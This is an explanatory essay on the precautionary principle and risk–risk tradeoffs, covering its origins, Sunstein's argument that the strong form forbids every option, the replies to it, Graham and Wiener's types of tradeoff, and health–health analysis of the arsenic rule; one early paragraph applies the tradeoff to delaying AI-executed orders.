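# Risk–Risk Tradeoffs and the Precautionary Principle: The Case For and Against Slowing AI-Executed Instructions

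## What do "precautionary principle" and "risk–risk tradeoff" mean?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with scientifically uncertain threats. The mildest versions let a government act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it is real. The strictest require the government to act, and require whoever wants to continue the activity to prove that it is safe. The idea entered German environmental policy in the 1970s, spread into treaties and European Union law, and now influences decisions about chemicals, food and medicines. Critics' main objection is that a precaution such as a ban, test or delay can reduce one risk while creating or increasing another, which is called a risk–risk tradeoff.

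New medicines show why both terms are needed. The European Union and many other governments forbid companies to sell a drug without prior approval. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes this as one way of applying the principle, because the law treats a drug as hazardous until the company produces evidence that it is not. The wait for approval protects patients from drugs that would have injured them, but when a drug works, the wait also leaves other patients to die of a disease it would have cured. Critics call this the "drug lag". *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, a 2003 law review article by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, uses it to ask whether long testing before sale or the opposite policy should be called "precautionary".

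Injury from a badly tested drug is the target risk here, which the precaution exists to reduce. Death from the untreated disease is the countervailing risk, which the precaution itself creates or raises. The lives the drug would have saved are an opportunity benefit, which people lose when a government bans or delays an activity. A precaution can also push people towards a different hazard, which Sunstein calls a substitute risk. For example, Christine Todd Whitman, who headed the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2001, said that the cost of removing natural arsenic from tap water had forced some water companies in the American West and Midwest to close, and that their customers had dug wells with worse water.

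The same tradeoff arises with AI systems that carry out orders immediately. Human subordinates take time over an order and sometimes refuse it. A rule that makes AI systems wait before acting restores that delay as a precaution against reckless or criminal orders, but it creates the countervailing risk that a rescue or a defence comes too late.

### How the principle spread

"Precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from *Vorsorge*, meaning care taken in advance. West Germany founded its environmental policy on the principle in the mid-1970s. Lawmakers there were worried about damage to forests and the sea, and they banned certain suspect substances although the evidence against them was inconclusive. The principle apparently first gained international recognition in 1982, when the United Nations General Assembly adopted the World Charter for Nature. Under the charter,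 an activity "should not proceed" where nobody fully understands its possible adverse effects. In London in 1987, ministers from the North Sea states accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before they had "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link.

Later writers most often quote two wordings from the 1990s. States agreed on the first in June 1992 at a conference in Rio de Janeiro, as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). A much smaller group wrote the second in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference house in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, counted 32 participants, including scientists, scholars, activists and treaty negotiators. Their statement, which appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998),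 has only the authority of the people who signed up to it, not that of governments.

By that time the European Union's treaty already required environmental policy to be based on the precautionary principle, but did not define it. The European Commission tried to clarify it with guidelines in February 2000. The Commission said the principle also applied to human, animal and plant health, and it wanted to stop governments from using precaution as an excuse for protecting their own producers from foreign competition.

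Whether a government has officially adopted the precautionary principle is a poor guide to how cautious it is in practice. The United States has never adopted the principle as a general basis for regulation, yet the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set air standards with "an adequate margin of safety". Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, but the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood. Sunstein doubts that anyone could rank countries by how precautionary they are, since each is cautious about some risks and relaxed about others.

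### Weak and strong forms

Setting the two famous wordings side by side brings out how much room the word "precaution" leaves.

| | United Nations, Rio, Principle 15 (1992) | SEHN, Wingspread statement (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "threats of serious or irreversible damage" | "threats of harm to human health or the environment" |
| Evidence | "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to wait | proof of "some cause and effect relationships" may be incomplete |
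| Response | states may not postpone "cost-effective measures" | "precautionary measures should be taken" |
| Burden of proof | no provision | on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" |

The Rio wording is the standard example of the weak form. A state cannot use unfinished science as a reason to postpone protective measures, but it can still argue that they cost too much. Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to the weak form, but he doesn't consider it empty. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until it was certain to be a problem, which is the attitude the weak form rules out.

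Under the strong form, a possible harm is enough to require protection, even when the science is uncertain. The Wingspread statement drops Rio's condition that the damage be serious or irreversible, along with its reference to cost, and shifts the burden of proof to the activity's proponent. How heavy that burden is depends on what the proponent has to show. A drug company can pass a fixed series of trials, but nobody can prove that a product will never hurt anyone. Some advocates have come close to asking for such proof. Brent Blackwelder, then president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2002 that where the risk is significant and the science uncertain, decisions should stop an activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

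Sunstein aims his criticism at a version like Blackwelder's. He takes the strong form to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high, as long as the risk meets a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility. Blackwelder's testimony shows that some people do hold this position. But it is cruder than the Wingspread text, which also calls for "an examination of the full range of alternatives, including no action". Anyone who examines those alternatives honestly will find the countervailing risks.

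Richard Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, a chapter by an American law professor, is the source of a finer division into four versions:

1. Nonpreclusion: a lack of scientific certainty does not by itself rule out regulating an activity that poses a risk of substantial harm.
2. Margin of safety: regulators hold an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted adverse effects.
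3. Best available technology: an activity that might do substantial harm must use the best available technology to limit it, unless its proponents show that there is no appreciable risk.
4. Prohibitory: regulators ban such an activity outright, unless its proponents show that there is no appreciable risk.

The nonpreclusion version is close to the Rio Declaration. The technology and prohibitory versions have the same trigger and burden of proof and differ only in what the regulator then does, though that difference matters a great deal in practice to a factory owner. Sunstein points out that one could extend the list indefinitely, with a version for every regulatory tool. A disclosure version, for instance, would require companies to tell people about an uncertain risk and let them choose, as with labels on genetically modified food.

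Stewart rejects the strong versions as "conceptually unsound", but he wants regulators to consider people's particular aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before a risky activity goes ahead. So he would accept delay, but only if it brings some benefit. A drug trial, for example, delays a drug's release but provides information about whether the drug works.

All these versions combine a harm, a level of evidence and a response. In the European Commission's guidelines, for example, the harm is a potentially dangerous effect that someone has identified and that may be inconsistent with the community's chosen level of protection. The Commission asks for as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, and the principle applies when that evaluation cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. The view of a minority of scientists can be enough if they are credible. The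 response may be a ban, a research programme, a public warning or a decision to do nothing.

The Commission also requires measures to be proportional to the level of protection, not to aim at zero risk, and to rest on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Authorities must review them as the science develops. The Commission accepts reversing the burden of proof for drugs, pesticides and food additives, and allows it elsewhere case by case, but refuses to make it a general rule, which is a much more limited position than Wingspread's. Sunstein finds the guidelines mostly sensible. His one reservation is that they give health precedence over economic considerations, because he thinks a very slight gain in health could not justify an enormous expense.

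### Why people wanted such a rule

The demand for precaution came largely from hazards that officials had been warned about but had not acted on. The main collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The first reports of injuries from radiation date from 1896, and the first credible warning about asbestos from 1898. Warnings about CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came in 1974. In each case preventive action followed far too late. Officials waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time they had it, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

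One reason this keeps happening is that, as the European Environment Agency observed, the costs of prevention are tangible, fall on identifiable parties and usually come soon, while the costs of inaction are vaguer, more widely spread and later. A factory owner facing a ban knows what it will cost, but the people who will fall ill in thirty years don't yet know it will happen to them. The Wingspread participants also blamed the usual methods, risk assessment and cost–benefit analysis, which in their view give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove, after the damage, what caused it.

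These histories are a strong argument against waiting for certainty, but weaker support for the strong form of the principle, because a collection built around neglected hazards cannot show how often alarms were false. The agency did describe regulation as a balance between being too restrictive on innovation and being too permissive. It also conceded that no one could have foreseen some of the harmful consequences in its case studies.

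### Risk, uncertainty and the two kinds of error

Arguments about precaution depend on how much a decision-maker knows, which decision theorists classify as risk, Knightian uncertainty or ignorance. Under risk, one knows the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each, as with a one percent chance of losing $1,980. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, one knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it, make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or fail. Under ignorance, one does not know all the possible outcomes. A government that approved CFCs before 1974, for example, did not know that ozone loss was possible.

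"Scientific uncertainty" in the official texts is looser than any of these, and usually means that nobody has proved a causal link. The difference matters because the standard method of weighing options needs probabilities. It calculates an option's expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The one percent chance of losing $1,980 has an expected value of minus $19.80. Sunstein notes that most people would still rather lose $20 for certain, which is also why they buy insurance. People are ordinarily willing to pay somewhat more than the expected loss to avoid a large one, and this explains part of the principle's appeal. Without probabilities, expected value can't be calculated, and some philosophers turn instead to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

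Cost–benefit analysis applies the same thinking to public policy by comparing a measure's total costs with its total benefits, usually in money. The EPA's plan to cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from fifty parts per billion to ten shows both the method and its weakness. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives it would save each year ranged from five to 112. That is more than $40 million per life on the low estimate and about $1.8 million on the high one, so an official willing to spend $10 million to save a life would reject the limit on the first estimate and adopt it on the second.

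Regulators who decide on such evidence can make two kinds of error. A false positive restricts something harmless, such as a safe and effective drug. A false negative permits something harmful, such as asbestos, which industry went on using for decades. The burden of proof largely determines which error is more common. If the public must prove harm, doubtful products stay on sale and false negatives accumulate. Requiring producers to prove safety keeps doubtful products off the market, including some good ones.

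The Wingspread participants mostly had false negatives in mind. When a toxic chemical has a harmless substitute, a false positive may do little harm beyond its financial cost, but with a drug, either error can kill people. Sunstein bases his main objection on such cases, arguing that the strong form of the principle, applied to every risk at stake, forbids every option a regulator has.

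## Why does Sunstein say the principle forbids every option?

Sunstein's argument is that serious harm is possible whichever way a regulator decides, so a rule against risking serious harm leaves the regulator nothing to choose. He made it briefly in a magazine article, *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), at length in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* in 2003, and again in a book, *Laws of Fear* (2005). It has four steps:

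1. The strong form forbids any step that might plausibly cause serious harm, unless someone shows that the harm will not happen.
2. In the disputed cases, leaving an activity unregulated is such a step, which is why people call for precaution.
3. Regulating the activity is such a step too, because regulation can take away benefits that would have saved lives or push people towards other hazards.
4. The strong form therefore forbids both leaving the activity alone and regulating it.

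The strong form of the principle also forbids partial restrictions, because they leave some of the target risk in place and create some of the countervailing risk, and it allows neither.

Sunstein defines the strong form of the principle as requiring regulation whenever an activity might be dangerous, which doesn't quite amount to banning every dangerous step. To reach a ban, he treats regulation itself as a risky activity that its proponents must prove safe. The Wingspread statement contrasts the proponent of an activity with the public, which suggests that its signatories were thinking of companies rather than ministries. But Sunstein can fairly ask why a death should count for less when a ministry's decision caused it, and much of the dispute is about that question.

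Sunstein argues that the principle gives no guidance, while other critics argue that it guides badly. The legal scholar Frank Cross argued in 1996 that it has perverse effects, and economists often object that a society guarding against every remote hazard would spend all its money and face a dim future. Sunstein thinks the economists overlook that the principle would also require precautions against a dim future. In his words, it "leads in no direction at all". Defenders therefore can't answer him by pointing to asbestos, where more caution would have saved many lives. That example would help against the charge that the principle is too cautious, but it shows only that a particular restriction would have been wise, not that the strong form would have picked that restriction over its alternatives.

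Whether a regulation is itself dangerous is a factual question, and not every regulation is. If a factory can replace a toxic dye with a harmless one at the same price, the strong form clearly supports the switch. Sunstein says only that the principle paralyses "in most real-world cases". He extends the argument to any expensive regulation because high costs may kill people by making them poorer, though he admits that researchers dispute this. The argument mostly doesn't apply to cheap precautions, which he is happy to recommend.

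### How precautions create risks

Sunstein's examples fall into two groups. Some precautions take away an opportunity benefit, and others bring about a substitute risk.

| Precaution | Risk it targets | Risk it creates | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict genetically modified food | Ecological damage and harm to health | Deaths that cheaper, healthier food would have prevented | Lost opportunity benefit |
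| Limit ozone at ground level | Illness and death from polluted air | More cataracts and skin cancer, since ozone filters sunlight | Lost opportunity benefit |
| Ban nuclear power | Accidents, possibly catastrophic | Global warming and air pollution from fossil fuels | Substitute risk |
| Ban asbestos | Cancer and lung disease | Cancer from some of the replacements | Substitute risk |
| Relocate 400,000 people after the Chernobyl nuclear accident | Illness from radiation | Anxiety, depression and suicide | Substitute risk |

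Sunstein's example for genetically modified food is golden rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A. He needs only the possibility of a serious loss, because under the strong form a possibility is enough. He doesn't claim that such crops will certainly save lives or that their benefits exceed their risks.

The asbestos example has better evidence. In 1989 the EPA prohibited most products containing asbestos, and the federal appeals court that reviewed the rule in 1991 noted that many of the likely substitutes were known to cause cancer. The nuclear example depends on what utilities would build instead. In 2003, Sunstein thought they would burn more fossil fuel because he considered solar power and other alternatives too difficult or expensive to fill the gap. That assumption is weaker now that renewable power is cheaper. The number of people a nuclear shutdown or a drug delay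 kills has to be measured, but the logical argument doesn't depend on it.

Keeping golden rice off the market leaves malnourished children as badly off as they already were, while an asbestos ban that leads a factory to use another carcinogen exposes its workers to a new risk. This difference between the two types of risk matters for one of the replies.

### Why the principle still seems to give answers

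People who apply the strong form usually reach a firm conclusion, often to restrict something new, which they shouldn't be able to do if it forbids every option. Sunstein argues that they "wear blinders" and notice only some of the risks. *Behind the Precautionary Principle* (2005), a chapter of his *Laws of Fear*, attributes this to five habits of mind and adds that politicians and interest groups exploit them.

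One is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losing something more than we like gaining the same thing. In experiments, people given a coffee mug or a chocolate bar valued it far more than people who weren't. Sunstein argues that people likewise count the harm from a new technology as a loss and the lives it would save as only a gain, so they hardly notice when a ban gives up those lives. People also tolerate familiar dangers, such as road accidents, which kill tens of thousands of people a year without causing much alarm.

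A belief that nature is benevolent has a similar effect, because it makes human intervention look like the main source of danger. Most people think natural chemicals are safer than synthetic ones, but 85 percent of the toxicologists in one survey disagreed. Researchers in England attributed 1,265 cancer deaths a year to radiation, and only 25 of those to human sources.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people lists of well-known men and women, and people thought each list contained more of whichever sex had the more famous names. Many people buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, then the number declines steadily as memories fade. Arsenic is a famous poison, so its danger comes to mind at once, whereas it takes some thought to see that strict rules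 for nuclear plants could lead to more coal smoke.

Sunstein's best experimental evidence concerns probability neglect, where people focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid an experiment that might cost them $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance of losing the money was one percent and $18 when it was 99 percent, roughly in line with the odds. When the risk was a short, painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10, so the odds made much less difference. A regulator who thinks about catastrophes this way will spend heavily on preventing remote ones and may not ask whether the precaution creates a more likely danger.

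Sunstein calls the last habit system neglect, the failure to see that changing one part of a system changes the others. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner built computer simulations of a poor region and asked people to improve life there. Many participants, including highly educated ones, produced disasters. They added cattle without foreseeing overgrazing, or drilled wells without foreseeing the effect on the food supply. The successful ones took small, reversible steps or considered the whole range of effects at once. New York parents made a similar mistake in 1993 when they demanded the removal of asbestos from schools. A child's risk of getting cancer from it was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. The parents changed their minds when they learned that the work would close the schools for weeks.

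The experiments establish these habits, but none of them tested people who were applying the precautionary principle, so Sunstein is inferring that the habits explain the principle's appeal. The New York parents fit this explanation only partly, because inconvenience changed their minds, not a rival danger to their children's health. The same habits can also make people too careless. For example, people who live on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance when there has been no recent flood. Sunstein accepts that people are often short-sighted and unrealistically optimistic, and that some dismiss real dangers as trivial so that they don't have to worry about them.

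This gives defenders a practical argument that the principle corrects official neglect. Sunstein agrees that it sometimes does. But he points out that environmental or health concerns often exist on both sides, and that officials may also neglect the people who would benefit from the new technology. Precaution can even do the most harm to the poor. Europe's strict limits on aflatoxin, a carcinogen found in nuts and grain, were expected to prevent one death a year in the European Union. World Bank economists estimated that the same limits would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe by 64 percent.

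Explaining why people find a rule attractive does not refute it, so the four steps alone must support Sunstein's claim that the principle forbids every option.

### Harris and Holm's paradox

John Harris and Søren Holm, two bioethicists at the University of Manchester, reached a similar conclusion about medicine in *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox* (2002). They were answering Walter Glannon, who wanted a cautious approach to treatments that would lengthen human life. Suppose a government imposes a moratorium on research into such treatments because they might do serious harm. If the treatments would have worked, people will die earlier than they otherwise would have. Early death is serious and irreversible, so the rule that called for the moratorium also forbids it. Harris and Holm call this a paradox of precaution and think it cannot be resolved. They conclude that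 nobody has yet given a persuasive reason for the moratorium.

The paradox depends on how Harris and Holm word the principle. Their version calls for measures that effectively prevent the possibility of harm, such as a moratorium or a prohibition, even if the harm is unlikely. They quote the Rio Declaration, which asks only for cost-effective measures, but their version omits that condition. A government following Rio could allow small trials before large ones. The small trials would put few people at risk and delay a successful treatment less than a moratorium would, and their results would help the government decide whether to continue. Harris and Holm have a good argument against banning research merely because harm is possible, but it is much weaker against testing in stages.

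The Swedish philosopher Per Sandin gave a different answer in *A Paradox Out of Context* (2006), arguing that a measure is precautionary only in relation to a particular danger. When a surgeon gives a patient antibiotics before an operation, the danger is infection, and the antibiotics are a precaution against it even though overuse helps resistant bacteria evolve. If the context fixes which danger counts, the principle doesn't also advise the surgeon to withhold the drug.

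Sandin's reply removes the contradiction, but only by ignoring harms that should count. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that there is no good reason to make a decision while ignoring plausible and significant harms from it. A hospital writing its rules for antibiotics, for example, should consider resistance. Steel adds that Sandin's reply seems to confirm Sunstein's diagnosis, since it makes ignoring some harms part of the rule. Holm (2006), in *Reply to Sandin*, also rejected the answer, insisting that attention to context does not dispel the paradox.

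### Which replies succeed?

Steel describes the objection as a dilemma. A weak version of the principle is true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, while a strong version is incoherent. A defender therefore needs a version that recommends something in disputed cases without also forbidding what it recommends.

Many defenders say, with good evidence, that Sunstein attacks a version almost nobody holds. The Rio Declaration requires nothing like the strong form, and neither does the wording of the European courts. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty to regulate AI, sets out that wording. When studies are too few or too inconclusive to settle whether a risk exists, but real harm to public health remains likely if it does, the principle "justifies the adoption of restrictive measures, provided they are non-discriminatory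 and objective". Here "justifies" means that a government may restrict the product but does not have to, so this version cannot paralyse anyone.

Sunstein can reply that the strong version has supporters. He quotes a declaration from the first European Seas at Risk conference, which says that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is sufficient to stop an activity. He also believes that his definition matches what many of the principle's most enthusiastic proponents mean, though he does not count them. He has never objected to the weak form, which he calls sensible and "a truism". A rule that merely permits regulation is legally useful because it prevents a company or a trading partner from getting a measure struck down for lack of proof, but the government must still decide whether the measure is wise. Defenders who rely on the weak form clear the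 courts and most governments of incoherence, but they concede that the strong form is incoherent.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) gives a bolder answer. It rejects as a "paralysis fallacy" the criticism that precautionary logic would stop anyone from ever crossing a road, because pedestrians look before they cross and one person's fatal mistake doesn't spread to everyone else. It reserves the principle for harms that could spread through a whole society. This excludes most of Sunstein's cases, including drug approval and arsenic, because the worst outcome on either side is limited. Restricting the principle this way is also a concession about ordinary risks. Sunstein makes a partly matching concession in *Laws of Fear*, where he finds maximin appealing for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

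Another common remedy is a higher standard of evidence. Regulators could act on a worry only if the evidence for it passes a fixed threshold, and apply the same threshold to worries about the precaution. Almost any rule has some conceivable bad effect, so this would rule out many rival fears, probably including some that Sunstein takes seriously. For instance, he suggests that strict limits on toxic chemicals might cause deaths because low doses of some of them could be good for people. Some evidence supports this, but a regulator could reasonably want more before relaxing a limit.

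Sunstein's strong form already includes a minimal threshold, so defenders who appeal to a threshold have to argue that regulators should set it higher. Steel shows that this isn't enough, because the principle still recommends both for and against a precaution whenever the harm from the precaution also passes the threshold. The harm from coal smoke easily passes, and so do the deaths in a drug lag, because doctors know that the untreated disease kills. Raising the threshold further would make the paralysis rarer, but it would also exclude the early warnings about asbestos and CFCs that made people want a precautionary principle.

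Some philosophers think Sunstein has overlooked a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. Most people believe it is worse to kill someone than to fail to rescue them. A company that sells a poisonous drug harms its customers, while a government that holds back a useful drug allows a disease to harm people. If the duty not to harm is much stronger than the duty to prevent harm, the two risks are unequal even when the expected deaths are the same, and the principle can favour the precaution. Sunstein might attribute this preference to loss aversion, but many people hold it as a considered moral belief, and naming a psychological cause does not show that they are wrong.

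Steel, crediting the philosopher Christian Munthe, objects that a regulation is also an action. If a government bans a chemical and the ban hurts people, the government has arguably harmed them. Its reason for the ban is a duty to protect the public, which on this view is the weaker kind of duty. So the distinction may count against regulation.

That objection seems too quick. A regulator who stops a factory from poisoning a river is enforcing the factory's own duty not to harm, which is different from an ordinary rescue. The distinction can therefore still support a precaution whose only downside is a lost benefit, as with golden rice. It helps much less when a precaution creates substitute risks, as the asbestos ban did by exposing workers to new carcinogens. Even for lost benefits, it only changes how much weight each side gets. Hardly anyone thinks a government should let any number of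 patients die to spare one person a side effect, so the defender still has to compare the harms on each side. For people who accept the distinction, this reply defeats the claim that a regulator must treat both risks alike, but it doesn't justify a rule of acting on every possible harm.

Steel's own answer is the most developed. Defenders had often said that the principle includes proportionality, meaning that the response should match the size of the threat, so a ban is only one option among many. Steel thinks that this is the right idea but too vague, because a mild precaution can also do enough harm to trigger the principle. He makes it precise in two steps. Every application of the principle has a knowledge condition (how good the evidence must be), a harm condition (how bad the damage must be) and a recommended precaution. Steel calls each way of filling in these three a version of the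 principle, and the user must choose a version to suit the case. He then adds two requirements:

- Consistency: the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against that precaution.
- Efficiency: among the precautions that pass the consistency test, the less costly is preferable.

Under one version of the principle that Steel mentions, any activity that might lead to irreversible harm should be banned. This version would ban nuclear power. But a ban might lead utilities to burn more coal, which might do irreversible damage to the climate, so the same version also forbids the ban. It therefore fails the consistency test and can't be used to justify closing the plants. Under another version, if there is some scientific evidence that an activity will lead to irreversible harm, people should replace it with an alternative if that is feasible. There is plenty of such evidence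 about coal. If a country can feasibly replace coal with wind power, and there is no comparable evidence that wind power does irreversible harm, the recommendation passes the test. Efficiency would then lead the country to choose the cheapest replacement that passes. This version gives definite advice in a case close to one of Sunstein's, without forbidding what it recommends.

Steel adds a rule for choosing among versions of the principle, which he calls the meta-precautionary principle. Under this rule, regulators may not use uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing about a serious threat to the environment. They should therefore avoid any version that would let scientific doubt delay them indefinitely, including one that keeps them comparing costs forever. The rule is close to the Rio Declaration, and Steel treats it as the most fundamental part of the principle. The other two parts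 are meant to select a policy, such as a particular limit for arsenic, which this rule does not do on its own.

This answers the charge of contradiction, because the consistency test removes any recommendation that would forbid itself. The charge that the principle gives no guidance still holds in some cases. Steel accepts that the principle cannot justify an action that no version consistently recommends, such as a preemptive war like the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Drug approval may often be like this. If the evidence that a drug will kill some patients is about as good as the evidence that withholding it will kill others, no version that counts both kinds of death will recommend either course, and the regulator must decide on other grounds. There is also some room to manipulate the result by choosing which harms to count. A version that counted only sudden accidents would recommend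 closing nuclear plants without considering the harm from coal smoke. Steel can object that such a version ignores how serious the smoke is, but the consistency test alone would not rule it out.

Sunstein predicted that anyone who repaired the strong form of the principle would end up with something that "increasingly resembles an effort to weigh" the health benefits of regulation against its health harms. Steel's version requires regulators to look for the risks of their own precautions, which is most of what Sunstein wanted from them, but it doesn't require them to assign each risk a probability before acting. It also places the burden on those who would use uncertainty as a reason to wait.

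## How are the risks of a precaution counted?

A regulator who agrees that precautions carry risks still has to find those risks and decide how much they matter. The best-known method comes from *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a collection of American case studies by researchers at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis.

The analyst names the target risk, lists the countervailing risks of each possible precaution, and compares the two sides by size, probability, timing and who bears them. In one of the book's cases, chlorine in drinking water, the target risk is cancer, which some people fear chlorinated water causes. The countervailing risk is infection by the microbes that chlorine kills. Any cancers would be uncertain and would take many years to appear, but people would probably fall ill soon after a city stopped disinfecting its water. Poor households would suffer most, because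 they could least afford bottled water or another way to disinfect their supply. This comparison makes it hard to defend simply removing the chlorine. A different disinfectant might do better, but the analyst would have to list its risks as well.

### Four types of tradeoff

Graham and Wiener classify tradeoffs by whether the precaution creates the same kind of harm it prevents, and whether the new harm falls on the same people.

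| Type | Harm created | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same kind | Same people | A ban on cyclamate, a sweetener suspected of causing cancer, led people to saccharin, which scientists then linked to cancer too |
| Risk substitution | Different kind | Same people | The flame retardant Tris protected children in treated pyjamas from burns but raised their risk of cancer |
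| Risk transfer | Same kind | Different people | Recycling lead batteries moves the danger of lead poisoning to smelter workers and their neighbours |
| Risk transformation | Different kind | Different people | Fuel economy standards reduce pollution but push buyers towards smaller cars, which protect people less in a crash |

"Risk substitution" here is narrower than Sunstein's "substitute risk", which can affect anyone. The categories can also overlap, since most people who breathe exhaust fumes also travel in cars.

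An offset is the easiest to assess, because the analyst can compare cancers with cancers. For the pyjamas, someone has to decide how bad a burn is compared with a tumour. Transfers raise a question of fairness that totals can hide. If recycling batteries prevented 100 cases of lead poisoning among the public and caused 100 among smelter workers and their neighbours, a simple count would show no change. In *Implementing A Precautionary Approach in Decisions Affecting Health, Safety, and the Environment* (2002), the MIT scholar Nicholas Ashford accepts risk assessment and tradeoff analysis but would judge the results by equity and justice instead of by the sum of costs and benefits. He defends precaution even where the uncertainty is small, especially when a hazard's costs and benefits are unfairly distributed.

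Graham and Wiener think risk transfers happen partly because the people who receive the risk have no voice in the decision. Specialised agencies are another cause, since an agency responsible for one kind of harm easily overlooks others. Courts have sometimes made agencies consider the harms they overlooked. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), the legal scholars Rascoff and Revesz describe a 1992 case in which a federal appeals court found that the highway safety agency had not adequately considered whether its fuel economy standard would cause more deaths on the road. One judge dissented because he thought the agency had considered the danger and reasonably dismissed it.

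In 1999 the same court told the EPA to consider whether ground-level ozone protects people from skin cancer and cataracts. The EPA had argued that the Clean Air Act let it consider only ozone's harmful effects, a reading the court found "bizarre". When the agency examined the protective effect, it concluded that losing some of that protection was negligible compared with the health benefits of cleaner air, although two economists complained that it had given too little weight to the science. Sunstein's paralysis argument depended only on the possibility of extra skin cancers, but a regulator who has estimated both effects may find the choice easy.

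Wiener calls the aim of such comparisons "optimal precaution", the level of protection that does the most good net of its costs and the risks it creates. The right policy then depends on the estimates, and may be a ban for one chemical and no action for another. Sunstein notes that Wiener still supports one part of the precautionary principle, placing the burden of proof on an activity's proponent, who can most easily produce the information, though Wiener warns that this may lead to too much regulation. Finding the optimal level, however, requires at least rough probabilities, which a regulator facing Knightian uncertainty lacks.

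### Can the cost of a rule kill people?

Some analysts count the expense of a precaution as a countervailing risk. Richer people live longer on average. A costly rule leaves people poorer through higher prices, lower wages or lost jobs, so they spend less on food, housing and medical care, and some of them die earlier. Health–health analysis, as economists call it, compares these deaths with the deaths the rule prevents. If the theory is right, an expensive enough rule can kill people even if it removes no useful product and introduces no new hazard.

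The most influential estimate is Ralph Keeney's, from 1990. Keeney used a 1973 study of how US death rates varied with social and economic status to calculate that every $7.25 million spent on regulation might cause one death. Stephen Williams, an American appeals court judge, cited Keeney's work when he rejected a trade union's claim that weaker regulation necessarily makes workers less safe, writing that "larger incomes enable people to lead safer lives".

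In 1992 the White House budget office used the same reasoning to hold up a rule on more than 600 air contaminants in workplaces, because lost jobs might make workers less healthy. Senator Edward Kennedy called this "Alice in Wonderland economics", and the office gave way within days of a congressional hearing. Congress's auditors later found that the office had applied the method incorrectly and had used it to get around a legal ban on weighing costs. Randall Lutter and John Morrall, who had done the analysis behind the office's objection, defended the method in a 1994 article, arguing that a rule may make health worse overall if it is exceptionally expensive relative to the health it is expected to protect.

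The main doubt is whether low income causes poor health. Poverty may make people ill, but illness also makes people poor, because the sick earn less and pay more for treatment. Either effect would produce the same correlation between income and health. Keeney assumed that income drives mortality but, according to Rascoff and Revesz, gave no theory of why. They also cite a 1999 study by the economist James Smith that tried to establish the direction of causation and got inconclusive results. If the link comes mostly from illness causing poverty, cutting a rule's cost would save few lives.

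Money spent on complying with a rule becomes someone's income. The economists Paul Portney and Robert Stavins pointed out that if a toxic waste clean-up hires unemployed workers, health–health analysis implies that those workers will live longer. A proper estimate would subtract these gains from the deaths attributed to the rule's cost, so $200 million spent on engineers and water filters would have a smaller net effect than $200 million thrown away.

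The number of deaths also depends on who pays. One paper that Sunstein cites found that a rule that takes wealth from the poorest fifth of the population causes twice as many deaths as one that takes it from the richest fifth. Rascoff and Revesz conclude that a government worried about these deaths could keep the rule and shift its cost to people who can afford it. This is a good answer when the government controls who pays, but a weaker one when a water company raises everyone's bills.

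Graham and Wiener leave the health effects of a rule's cost out of risk tradeoff analysis because all government spending may make people poorer, so the problem isn't specific to safety rules. Rascoff and Revesz reply that other government decisions also create direct hazards, and nobody excludes direct hazards for that reason. Their argument is stronger. If a rule's cost does kill people, those deaths belong in the comparison, even though the cost of a new motorway might also kill people.

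### The arsenic rule in lives

On the figures Sunstein reports, the stricter arsenic limit would cost about $200 million a year and save five to 112 lives. At Keeney's figure of one death per $7.25 million in costs, that expense would cause about 28 deaths a year. The rule would then cause 23 more deaths than it prevents if it saves five lives, and prevent 84 more than it causes if it saves 112.

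This calculation overstates the deaths because Keeney's amount is in 1980 dollars and the EPA's costs are not. Rascoff and Revesz convert his figure to $14.7 million in 1999 dollars, close to the $15 million that Lutter, Morrall and the economist Kip Viscusi estimated separately in 1999. The converted figure halves the estimated deaths from the rule's cost to about 14. Economists have since put the amount at $75 million or more, which would reduce the estimate to about four deaths after adjusting the rule's cost for inflation.

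| Spending per death | Deaths from the rule's cost each year | Net effect if the rule saves 5 | Net effect if the rule saves 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
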